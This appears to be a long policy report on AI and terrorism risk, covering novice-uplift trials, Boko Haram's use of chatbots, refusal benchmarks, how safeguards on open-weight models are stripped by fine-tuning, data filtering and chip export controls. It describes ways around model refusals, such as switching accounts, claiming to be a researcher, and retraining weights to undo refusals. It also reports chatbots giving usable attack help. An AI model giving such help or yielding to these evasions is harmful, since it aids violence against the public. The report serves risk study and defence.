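Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest to significance, with 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeding. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also completed this task about six days sooner.

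There were other signs that AI helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA. Models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong suppliers for that task, so although the AI group asked for materials sooner, it was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

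Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This makes sense because some of the work, such as judging whether cells look healthy, is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. Some participants also made poor use of the models; forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But the heaviest users of the models were no more successful at growing cells than the others.

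Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Anyone who judges the danger of these models without having tried to use one in a laboratory may be overestimating how much they help, as the second group did.

### What the result can rule out

A trial can easily miss a real effect when so few people succeed. The AI group's success rate on the core tasks was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This means, roughly, that AI could have cut the success rate to a quarter of what it would have been, or made it more than two and a half times as high.

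When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group would complete the core tasks and that the AI group's rate would be a little more than double that, at 40.4%. That effect lies inside the interval, so the trial can't rule out the effect it was designed to find. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, also a little more than double. Both predictions were much too high, but the ratio between them could still be right.

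Hong and colleagues later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

They also combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model, to use more of the data than an analysis of the core tasks alone. The model estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

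AI probably gave these novices a small advantage and very probably didn't give them a large one. A fourfold improvement is well outside both ranges. But "no significant difference" doesn't rule out an effect that would matter to a security official. If AI had made success on the core tasks 2.6 times as likely, about 17% of novices would have managed them instead of 6.6%.

The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the supplies they needed, and they never had to combine their separate tasks into one project. This probably made both groups more successful than people starting from nothing would be. It isn't clear whether this raised or lowered the advantage of using AI, since a model might be quite useful for setting up a laboratory or might lead a beginner into expensive mistakes.

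The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Advance registration and blind judging left little room for a funder to influence the result.

### Why novices did so much better on screen

A computer-based study, also from February 2026, seems at first to contradict the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The low end of that interval is about the same as the high end of the laboratory trial's.

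The study used eight sets of problems relevant to the misuse of biology. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with science backgrounds and programming skills did longer design and coding tasks, and each was either given AI for all of them or worked without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

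On three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, the novices with AI beat experts who worked without it. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. Some novices evidently ignored good answers or prompted the models poorly. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

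This study also has weaknesses. It was small, and participants knew which condition they were in. Some had tested language models before, which most novices haven't. A few found published answers to some questions online, so Zhang and colleagues ended one of the eight sets early. None of this seems likely to explain a fourfold difference.

Participants in both studies could use many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. A test question only requires the right answer, while a novice in a laboratory also has to recognise that the answer is right, carry it out by hand, and notice when something goes wrong days later. If a model gives ten instructions and one is wrong, a test-taker loses one mark, but in an experiment the mistake can ruin the other nine steps, and a beginner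 may not know which instruction to doubt.

The gap is also partly due to different starting success rates. Going from 5% to 20% is a fourfold improvement, but 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so even a 100% success rate would have been only 1.8 times as high. This doesn't explain the results on the harder laboratory tasks, where almost everyone failed and a much larger improvement was possible.

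The two results are consistent if models have made knowledge much easier to get while a lack of practical skill still holds beginners back. An attacker needs both planning and skilled work. The computer study mostly measured help with planning, while the laboratory trial measured help with skilled work.

People who already have laboratory skills may benefit differently from AI, because they can spot bad answers and use good ones. Hong and colleagues mention several projects in which AI systems helped trained researchers work faster. Neither study measured how much AI helped trained biologists, so the small effect on novices is weak evidence that AI would be of little help to a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which recruited scientists.

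### Newer models and chemical weapons

The models in both studies date from around mid-2025. Anyone can now download a model that matches those in the trial on general tests, and closed models are well ahead of them. Hong and colleagues say that newer systems built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, make significantly fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences and writing laboratory procedures. Errors of this kind were a major reason participants got so little help with assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models can do.

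AI companies also run their own trials. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift when novices used Claude 4 to work on acquiring a biological weapon, and that this contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants, and one unusually able person can change the result of a trial that small.

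According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a December 2025 study from RAND, an American research institute, found that current models could successfully guide users through technical processes needed to develop biological weapons. This is a serious finding, but the laboratory trial showed that a novice can have correct guidance and still be far from carrying it out correctly.

There is less research on AI and chemical weapons. The best-known experiment dates from 2022 and didn't involve a language model. Scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, changed a program they used to find new drugs to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including some known nerve agents, but the scientists didn't make any of them.

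The experiment showed that a tool for designing medicines can also design poisons. This matters less for terrorism than it might seem from the number of poisons designed, because attackers can already choose from known agents, and a longer list doesn't help them make or spread any. A chatbot that could help an amateur fix a failed production step would probably be more dangerous than one that could invent a new agent.

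### How Boko Haram used chatbots

Trials measure what volunteers can do, but Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, asked former members of a terrorist organisation what they had done. Her study, *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, came out on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* says it is based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, says she held the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026. One of Boko Haram's two main factions, Islamic State West Africa Province, is aligned with Islamic State.

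The interviewees described an organised effort to use AI. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign jihadists came to the Islamic State faction's camps to teach selected commanders to use it, and provided laptops. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Both factions set up special units that managed accounts and paid subscriptions, put questions to the models and passed the answers to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves.

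Former members said they used AI before, during and after attacks. It helped them identify captured military equipment, repair weapons, improve explosives and work out what had gone wrong. One recalled an attack where the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60. He said AI helped them learn that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

All this involved conventional weapons. Some interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons, but HSToday reports that the group's use of AI has remained conventional.

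The tools they named were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. DeepSeek and Meta have also published open-weight models, but the units used accounts and subscriptions, which companies could monitor. The services sometimes refused requests, but trained users found ways around the refusals, asked their foreign contacts for help, or switched accounts when a company blocked one.

The study doesn't measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's abilities, and it doesn't claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI. The interviewees described events from memory, and they may have credited a chatbot with improvements that came from practice or from their foreign trainers. An experienced officer might also have advised them to send fewer fighters. Still, the factions assigned staff to this work and paid for subscriptions over a long period, which suggests they found the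 answers useful.

The study's main lesson for the debate about open models is that closed services are not a safe baseline. An organised group got harmful help from several of them and seems to have found them good enough. The companies could at least close the group's accounts, but they could not have cut off a model downloaded to the group's own laptops.

Juelich writes that the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for Congress, reported on 18 November 2026 that four ordinary chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Indian prosecutors reportedly said that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi had used both ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about building explosive devices.

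### Asking models a terrorist's questions

Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit based in London, has tried to measure how readily models give this kind of help. It announced the results of its first benchmark in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (July 2026). The group put nearly 2,500 requests to 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The requests covered 26 of the about 150 ways it thinks terrorists could misuse AI.

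The models refused 57% of the requests outright. For another 15%, they first refused, then gave the information anyway. About a third of all answers offered usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

*Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 CTC Sentinel article about the benchmark, reports that the testers graded each answer by how much it added to what a competent person could have found online in a similar time. An automated program ran equivalent web searches for each request to provide the comparison. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources. Nine gave accurate, detailed instructions that someone could act on.

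This comparison is a good answer to the claim that everything is already on the internet. But it compares texts, whereas the laboratory trial compared what people could do. So the finding that a third of answers were helpful doesn't show how much attackers' chances of success would rise.

The benchmark also contains some of the little evidence on chemical weapons. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. Developers may have trained their models to refuse mainly the most obviously dangerous requests. The refusal rate doesn't show how accurate or useful the models' answers about chemical weapons were. The count of nine models that gave detailed instructions doesn't show this either, because it combines chemical weapons with explosives.

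Users could often change a model's answer just by giving a different reason for asking. Models complied with 17% of technical requests that stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. Real researchers do ask such questions, so developers can't train a model to refuse them all without making it less useful.

Tech Against Terrorism found that being open or closed did not separate safe models from unsafe ones. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which anyone can download, ranked safest. China's MiniMax, another open-weight model, came close behind. The test included too few closed models (four) to compare the two groups well, but it does show that a developer can release an open model that usually refuses harmful requests. Two other open models, tested with their safeguards removed, complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

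The tests were easy to pass in some ways, because each consisted of a single question in English with no follow-up. A patient user would probably get more help. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed a larger test in October 2026, which covered more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. That standard is sensible for a product that millions of people use, but a model could refuse all but one of several hundred requests and still fail, so the failure rate is a poor measure of how much help a typical model gives.

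Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a record of real incidents, which by July included more than 30 cases of terrorism, extremism or mass violence in which AI had given practical help. These cases were linked to more than 70 deaths, though the attackers did not necessarily need the AI's help. The record probably undercounts such cases, because it includes only those that became public, often months or years after the attacker consulted a model.

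### The case for doubt

Many terrorism researchers think this danger gets too much attention. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (CTC Sentinel, May 2026), Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue that AI makes some terrorist activities more efficient but has not been shown to transform them. They judge a technology by its capability, availability and effect. AI is widely available and can speed up propaganda and research, but they find little evidence that a chatbot's answers lead to new methods of attack.

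Terrorists usually choose weapons that are cheap, reliable and easy to get. They were turning to knives and vehicles while politicians worried about weapons of mass destruction and then about cyberterrorism. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never showed a serious ability to use them. President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks in 2009, but Glazzard and colleagues say that nobody has since confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation.

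They also think exaggerating the threat of AI-enabled terrorism is harmful, because it diverts money and attention from other threats and because fear can lead to bad decisions. Their example is the 2003 Iraq war, which governments justified partly by the danger that terrorists might get weapons of mass destruction.

Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian make a similar argument in CSIS's report. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks over the past decade. A group that experiments with something more complicated may waste scarce money or expose itself to the police. Many attacks fail because the attackers panic, make basic mistakes or can't organise transport, and a chatbot can't do much about that. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make less capable attackers modestly more competent, without greatly increasing the number of sophisticated attacks.

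Most terrorist groups have a reason to avoid starting a pandemic, because the disease would also spread to supporters they don't want to kill. Members of apocalyptic cults and individuals who hate society as a whole are more likely to want one. There are far fewer of these people than there are terrorists overall, but they have less reason to hold back.

The sceptics underestimated how quickly jihadist groups would adopt generative AI. Glazzard and colleagues cited an unpublished paper in which the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer observed that jihadists appeared not to be using it and had no operational need for it. Two months later, Juelich's interview study described two jihadist factions with dedicated AI units. But the sceptics were largely right about what the groups would do with the technology, since Boko Haram used AI to get better at the kind of fighting it already did.

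*Guardrails Under Test* argues that if terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, as sceptics say, then an open model with its safeguards removed, running on a private computer, should suit them very well. This is convincing for small models, but the most capable open ones still need expensive hardware.

Even a small uplift might matter if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a small group causes a pandemic that kills a million people. If AI made this 1.4 times as likely, it would add an average of 400 deaths a year. If the original chance were 1 in a million, it would add less than one. The trials help estimate the 1.4, but nobody has a reliable figure for the original chance. CSIS accepts that small probabilities of catastrophe justify continued vigilance, so sceptics and people who worry about biological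 attacks disagree partly about how small the probability is.

### Predicting the first major attack

Sceptics and their critics have mostly argued about what terrorists could or might do, which makes it hard to prove either side wrong. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), by Stephen Casper, Juelich and their co-authors, is more testable. It examines how a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI's help might come about, concentrating on mistakes that AI developers, distributors and governments could make at different stages of a model's life. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the attack may occur.

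In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to the causes. This can reveal weak points in time to fix them, but a plausible story about an attack is not evidence that the attack is likely. The Belfer Center paper's predictions are more useful than its scenarios for judging likelihood, because future events can prove them wrong.

Such predictions may be hard to check, however. Investigators would need to find out which model the attackers used, what they asked it, and whether they could have managed without it. If the attackers used a company's service, investigators might learn the first two from its records. If they ran a downloaded model, the only record might have been on a computer they destroyed. Public cases will therefore tend to involve closed models even if attackers use open ones just as often. This may be part of the reason most cases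 known so far involve ChatGPT and its competitors.

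## Whether built-in safeguards survive publication

Filters, monitoring and account bans work only while the developer runs the model. Trained refusals remain in the published weights, but people who have the weights can usually undo that training cheaply. The most durable defence so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. This works much better for biology than for hacking, and it only makes a dangerous ability harder to restore, not impossible.

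### Which safeguards travel with the weights

| Safeguard | How it works | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| **Filters on requests and answers** | A separate program blocks dangerous text | Users can leave the program out |
| **Monitoring and bans** | The developer watches accounts and closes some | Neither applies to private copies |
| **Trained refusals** | Training teaches the model to decline | Present in every copy, but further training can remove them |
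| **Unlearning** | Further training suppresses a subject the model already knows | Present in every copy, but usually easy to reverse |
| **Filtered training data** | The model never reads the dangerous material | Harder to reverse, because someone has to teach the model the subject |

Closed models seem to rely heavily on safeguards that are lost when a model is published. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of safe and risky hacking tasks, recorded 5,614 refusals from closed models, 99.5% of which came from the companies' filters or a switch to a fallback model. When a filter stops a request at once, there is no record of what the model would have done, so the models might have refused many of these requests anyway. But three open-weight models completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks, a higher share than any closed model.

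Gomes objects that restricting open weights misses the real problem, because researchers also removed safeguards from OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through a service that let customers fine-tune it. Such services are a real weakness, but the company can inspect customers' training examples, test the resulting model or stop offering the service. Open models may also make closed ones less secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use an open model to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, because monitoring would make it harder to search the closed models directly.

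### How long trained refusals last

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a dangerous request but leaves most of its knowledge in place, and further training can reverse the change. Tse and colleagues note that the difference in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and one without grows with model size, so removing refusals matters more as models improve.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering. The researchers scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. They counted only alterations that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%, which excludes models that agree to everything but have become too incompetent to help. Under the most effective attack, every model's harmfulness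 score was above 0.74. Most of the models were small, with up to 8 billion weights, but the researchers also tested models with 32 and 70 billion.

According to Casper and colleagues, people who invent defences commonly claim that their methods resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, each of which adjusts the weights slightly. Independent testers have found that the best methods last only several hundred steps. An inventor may test only a few kinds of attack, while a real attacker can keep trying others.

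The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that unlearning can also be reversed, with further training on fewer than 100 examples, and calls technical protections for open-weight models "immature".

Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own paperwork should then retest the model's safety.

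### OpenAI's worst-case test

Transformer reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since OpenAI released the model in August 2025. OpenAI had expected this and made such versions itself before the release. Other developers had mostly reported how often their released models refused unsafe requests, which doesn't show what a determined attacker could do with the weights.

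For the test described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain gpt-oss-120b but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They first produced a version that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained the model further to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. OpenAI did not publish the altered weights.

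The open baselines were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, which showed what attackers could already download. The closed baseline was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. If the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was probably below that level too.

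In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of R1-0528. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but usually by a small margin. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. Wallace and colleagues probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added, because they didn't give the other open models the same misuse training.

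The extra training helped much less with hacking. Scores on professional-level competition puzzles barely changed, and every version of gpt-oss stayed below o3. No model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from poor time management, trouble using its tools, or abandoning a promising approach too early, and had little to do with hacking itself.

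OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available to the public but would not greatly advance them. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the weights. Transformer reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

The baselines are now badly out of date. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks, and that Kimi K2.5 led in web search and browsing a month later. These results don't cover biology. In hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on AISI's simulated networks show that it can sustain the kind of long task that gpt-oss failed at.

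Developers now use gpt-oss as a baseline for their own releases. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that the company's new model did no better on chemical and biological tests than gpt-oss-120b and two other open models. Small increases in risk can add up, so Wallace and colleagues wanted developers to consider the total risk as well as the risk added by each release. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

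### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version of the filter removed everything flagged, about 8% to 9% of the documents. A milder version used a second program to keep flagged documents that were harmless in the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

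The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They did much worse on biology questions that experts had chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. When the questions didn't list the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The researchers then tried to teach the missing subject with 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added later. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the safeguards added to other models after training.

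Ten thousand training steps are still a small obstacle for someone with the right data. Casper and colleagues say that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the data may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the documents and test questions they used, which also cover other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to create. They expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. A state laboratory could probably assemble it, but most lone attackers would have to wait for someone else to publish a retrained copy.

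Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. An additional safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this. But when the researchers both trained the models further and gave them the abstracts, every defence they tested failed.

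This is a serious limitation, because users can connect an open model to a search engine or give it a textbook. But answering a question from an abstract is much easier than guiding a long project. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model trained without knowledge of a subject can use search results as well as one that has it. Human experts search their own field better than beginners, so missing knowledge could still slow the model down.

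OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. It filtered hazardous biology text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved some other biological data. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without halving this data. The remaining half may have been enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues suspect that results depend on how developers filter the data, but companies often don't publish enough detail to compare their methods.

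### Stronger resistance in 2026

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training that pushed the model away from an unwanted subject while it was still learning everything else. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They measured how much medical text it took for each model to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one.

In the model with about 1 billion weights, filtering alone withstood 100,000 tokens of further training, and the combined method withstood 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model, so the method may work even better in larger ones. But the largest model tested was less than a hundredth the size of gpt-oss-120b, and 2.09 million tokens was only 0.010% of the text originally used to train that tested model.

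These numbers seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted training on 300 million tokens. This is probably partly because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested models with biology questions. A model may pick up the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer difficult questions. The subjects, models and filters also differed, so neither figure is a general estimate of how long the effects of filtering last.

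Some developers already filter the training data for specialised biological models. Evo 2's data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, and ESM3-open's excludes many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests how well such filtering resists further training, and reports that nobody had tested this before.

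### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. A model trained without documents about a particular virus can't easily infer the virus's properties from general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues think this explains why filtering seems to work for scientific knowledge but not for offensive language or a tendency to comply with harmful requests, neither of which requires precise knowledge.

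Hacking depends much more on ordinary programming skill. Finding a flaw in a program requires understanding what the program does and how it might go wrong, and so does repairing it. Filtering everything useful to a hacker out of the training data would remove bug reports, manuals and much ordinary code. Bengio and colleagues cite coding as a case where limiting a dangerous ability conflicts with making a useful product. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defence. K3.1 Pro did well on AISI's simulated networks even though Moonshot says it had cut hacking data from the model's training data.

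Filtering has a drawback in biology too. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed their models' knowledge of medicine, the models also became worse at biology, though by much less. A company could offer vaccine researchers an unfiltered model through its own service, but the researchers would lose the privacy and control of running it themselves.

### A lock that the holder can't remove

The United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks, called permissive action links, in the 1960s. The weapon won't arm without the right code, and some later versions of the lock disable it after too many wrong attempts. A thief might get around the lock by taking the weapon apart, but could ruin their only weapon.

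Someone trying to remove a published model's safeguards can keep a spare copy and start again after every failure. The safeguards are stored in the same numbers, called weights, as the model's useful abilities, and anyone who can train the model can change them. Nobody has yet built a safeguard for published weights that the holder can't remove.

Casper and colleagues discuss several partial substitutes. A developer could make a model run only on approved hardware, but many users don't have the specialised equipment this would require. It could also release encrypted weights that work only with inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, and gpt-oss-120b has thousands of times as many. Or the developer could keep part of the model on its own server, though this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the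 missing part if it is small.

None of these methods lets users run the complete model independently, so Casper and colleagues don't count them as open-weight releases in the usual sense. They see the methods as possible intermediate steps that would let a developer watch for problems before publishing the full weights.

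## Whether computer chips can be controlled as fissile material is

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Governments can make it harder for a rival to train such a model by restricting access to these chips, much as they make it harder to build nuclear weapons by restricting enrichment equipment. Chip controls do little to stop people from using a model that has already been published, because running it takes so few chips. The controls also become less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation.

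### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the main case for governing AI through compute, meaning chips and the work they do. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but data and algorithms are easy to copy, and free countries can't ration people. Sastry and colleagues think compute is easier to govern because it can be detected, measured and withheld from users, and because a few companies dominate its supply chain.

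Large training runs are detectable because they use so much hardware and electricity. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. A run of 10^26 operations, a figure that several AI laws use, would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days and draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. Such a run is harder to hide than a centrifuge plant. But chips aren't radioactive, so a crate of them is harder to detect at a border than nuclear material.

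Compute is excludable because a supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, as it can refuse to deliver uranium. But a chip's owner can rent it over the internet to someone on another continent, whereas nobody can enrich uranium remotely using a centrifuge in another country.

Compute is easier to quantify than nuclear material in one way, since inspectors can count chips exactly but can measure plutonium in a solution only to within some margin of error. But they can infer much less about purpose from the count, because the same chips can train a translation model or a hacking model, while uranium enriched to 90% has few civilian uses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable test can show in advance that a finished AI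 system will cause harm.

Chips compare best with uranium in their supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. It relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. By contrast, each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chip design is becoming less concentrated than manufacturing. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre AI chips at over 90%, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million of Nvidia's H100s.

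### What nuclear inspections suggest

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined whether countries could check that others were obeying an agreement on AI training. It reviewed nonproliferation treaties, American-Soviet and American-Russian arms limits, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest inspection system for each kind of agreement had no known major failures and had detected the few serious violations states were known to have attempted. Earlier, weaker systems had failed, most notably in Iraq.

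This record is encouraging, although it wouldn't include undiscovered violations. Under a different treaty, Syria hid chemical weapons from inspectors for more than a decade.

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, inspecting chips need not be harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed. A government might not want to disclose where its data centres are, but nearly all countries have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. By rough calculations, the direct cost of chip inspections would be no more than countries already accept for nuclear inspections. Governments could start with a weak system and strengthen it later, as they did when they extended nuclear inspections from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities.

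The argument covers only AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. It also depends on secure ways to check what those chips have done, which engineers still had to develop. Baker thought governments would tolerate less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while they saw AI as a lower priority.

### Export rules and smuggling

The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, but its rules have changed repeatedly. The first rules depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. The United States blocked that chip a year later. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model behind R1, in about two months. Its engineers rewrote software to work around the slow connections. This suggests that proposals to prevent large training runs by limiting how chips communicate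 may not work.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It computed much more slowly than an H100 but had more and faster memory, which made it well suited to running finished models. The US government restricted it in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July, the kind of change that makes a lasting control system hard to build. In December Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which computes more than six times as fast as the H20, if the government received a 25% cut. The Commerce Department began considering applications case by case in January 2026.

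Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips entered China in three months of 2025. Gomes reports that in the $160 million case American prosecutors announced in December 2025, smugglers falsified shipping papers to hide where H100s and H200s were going.

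If the median estimate is right and the chips were all H100s, they could carry out almost five training runs of 10^26 operations at once, but many buyers probably hold them in smaller groups. A company may not need smugglers, since Chinese developers have rented restricted chips in data centres in Southeast Asia.

Still, the controls seem to have left China with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to limited training computation. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American companies might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Chinese companies have an interest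 in complaining about export controls, but DeepSeek had little reason to publicise a weakness in its own model.

The policy may also encourage China to build a supply chain that America can't restrict, as Sastry and colleagues warned. A broader agreement might give more countries a reason to cooperate. Hatz describes a proposal, "Chips for Peace", in which members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI, and together restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. The proposal resembles the bargain in the nuclear nonproliferation treaty and is open to the same complaint, that a few advanced countries decide what everyone else may have.

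### Training across distant sites

A developer could try to avoid attention by dividing a training run among many small sites. This is difficult because chips normally exchange updates after every training step, which requires very fast connections. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that reduces how often sites need to communicate. Each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps, then the sites combine their changes and continue training from the result.

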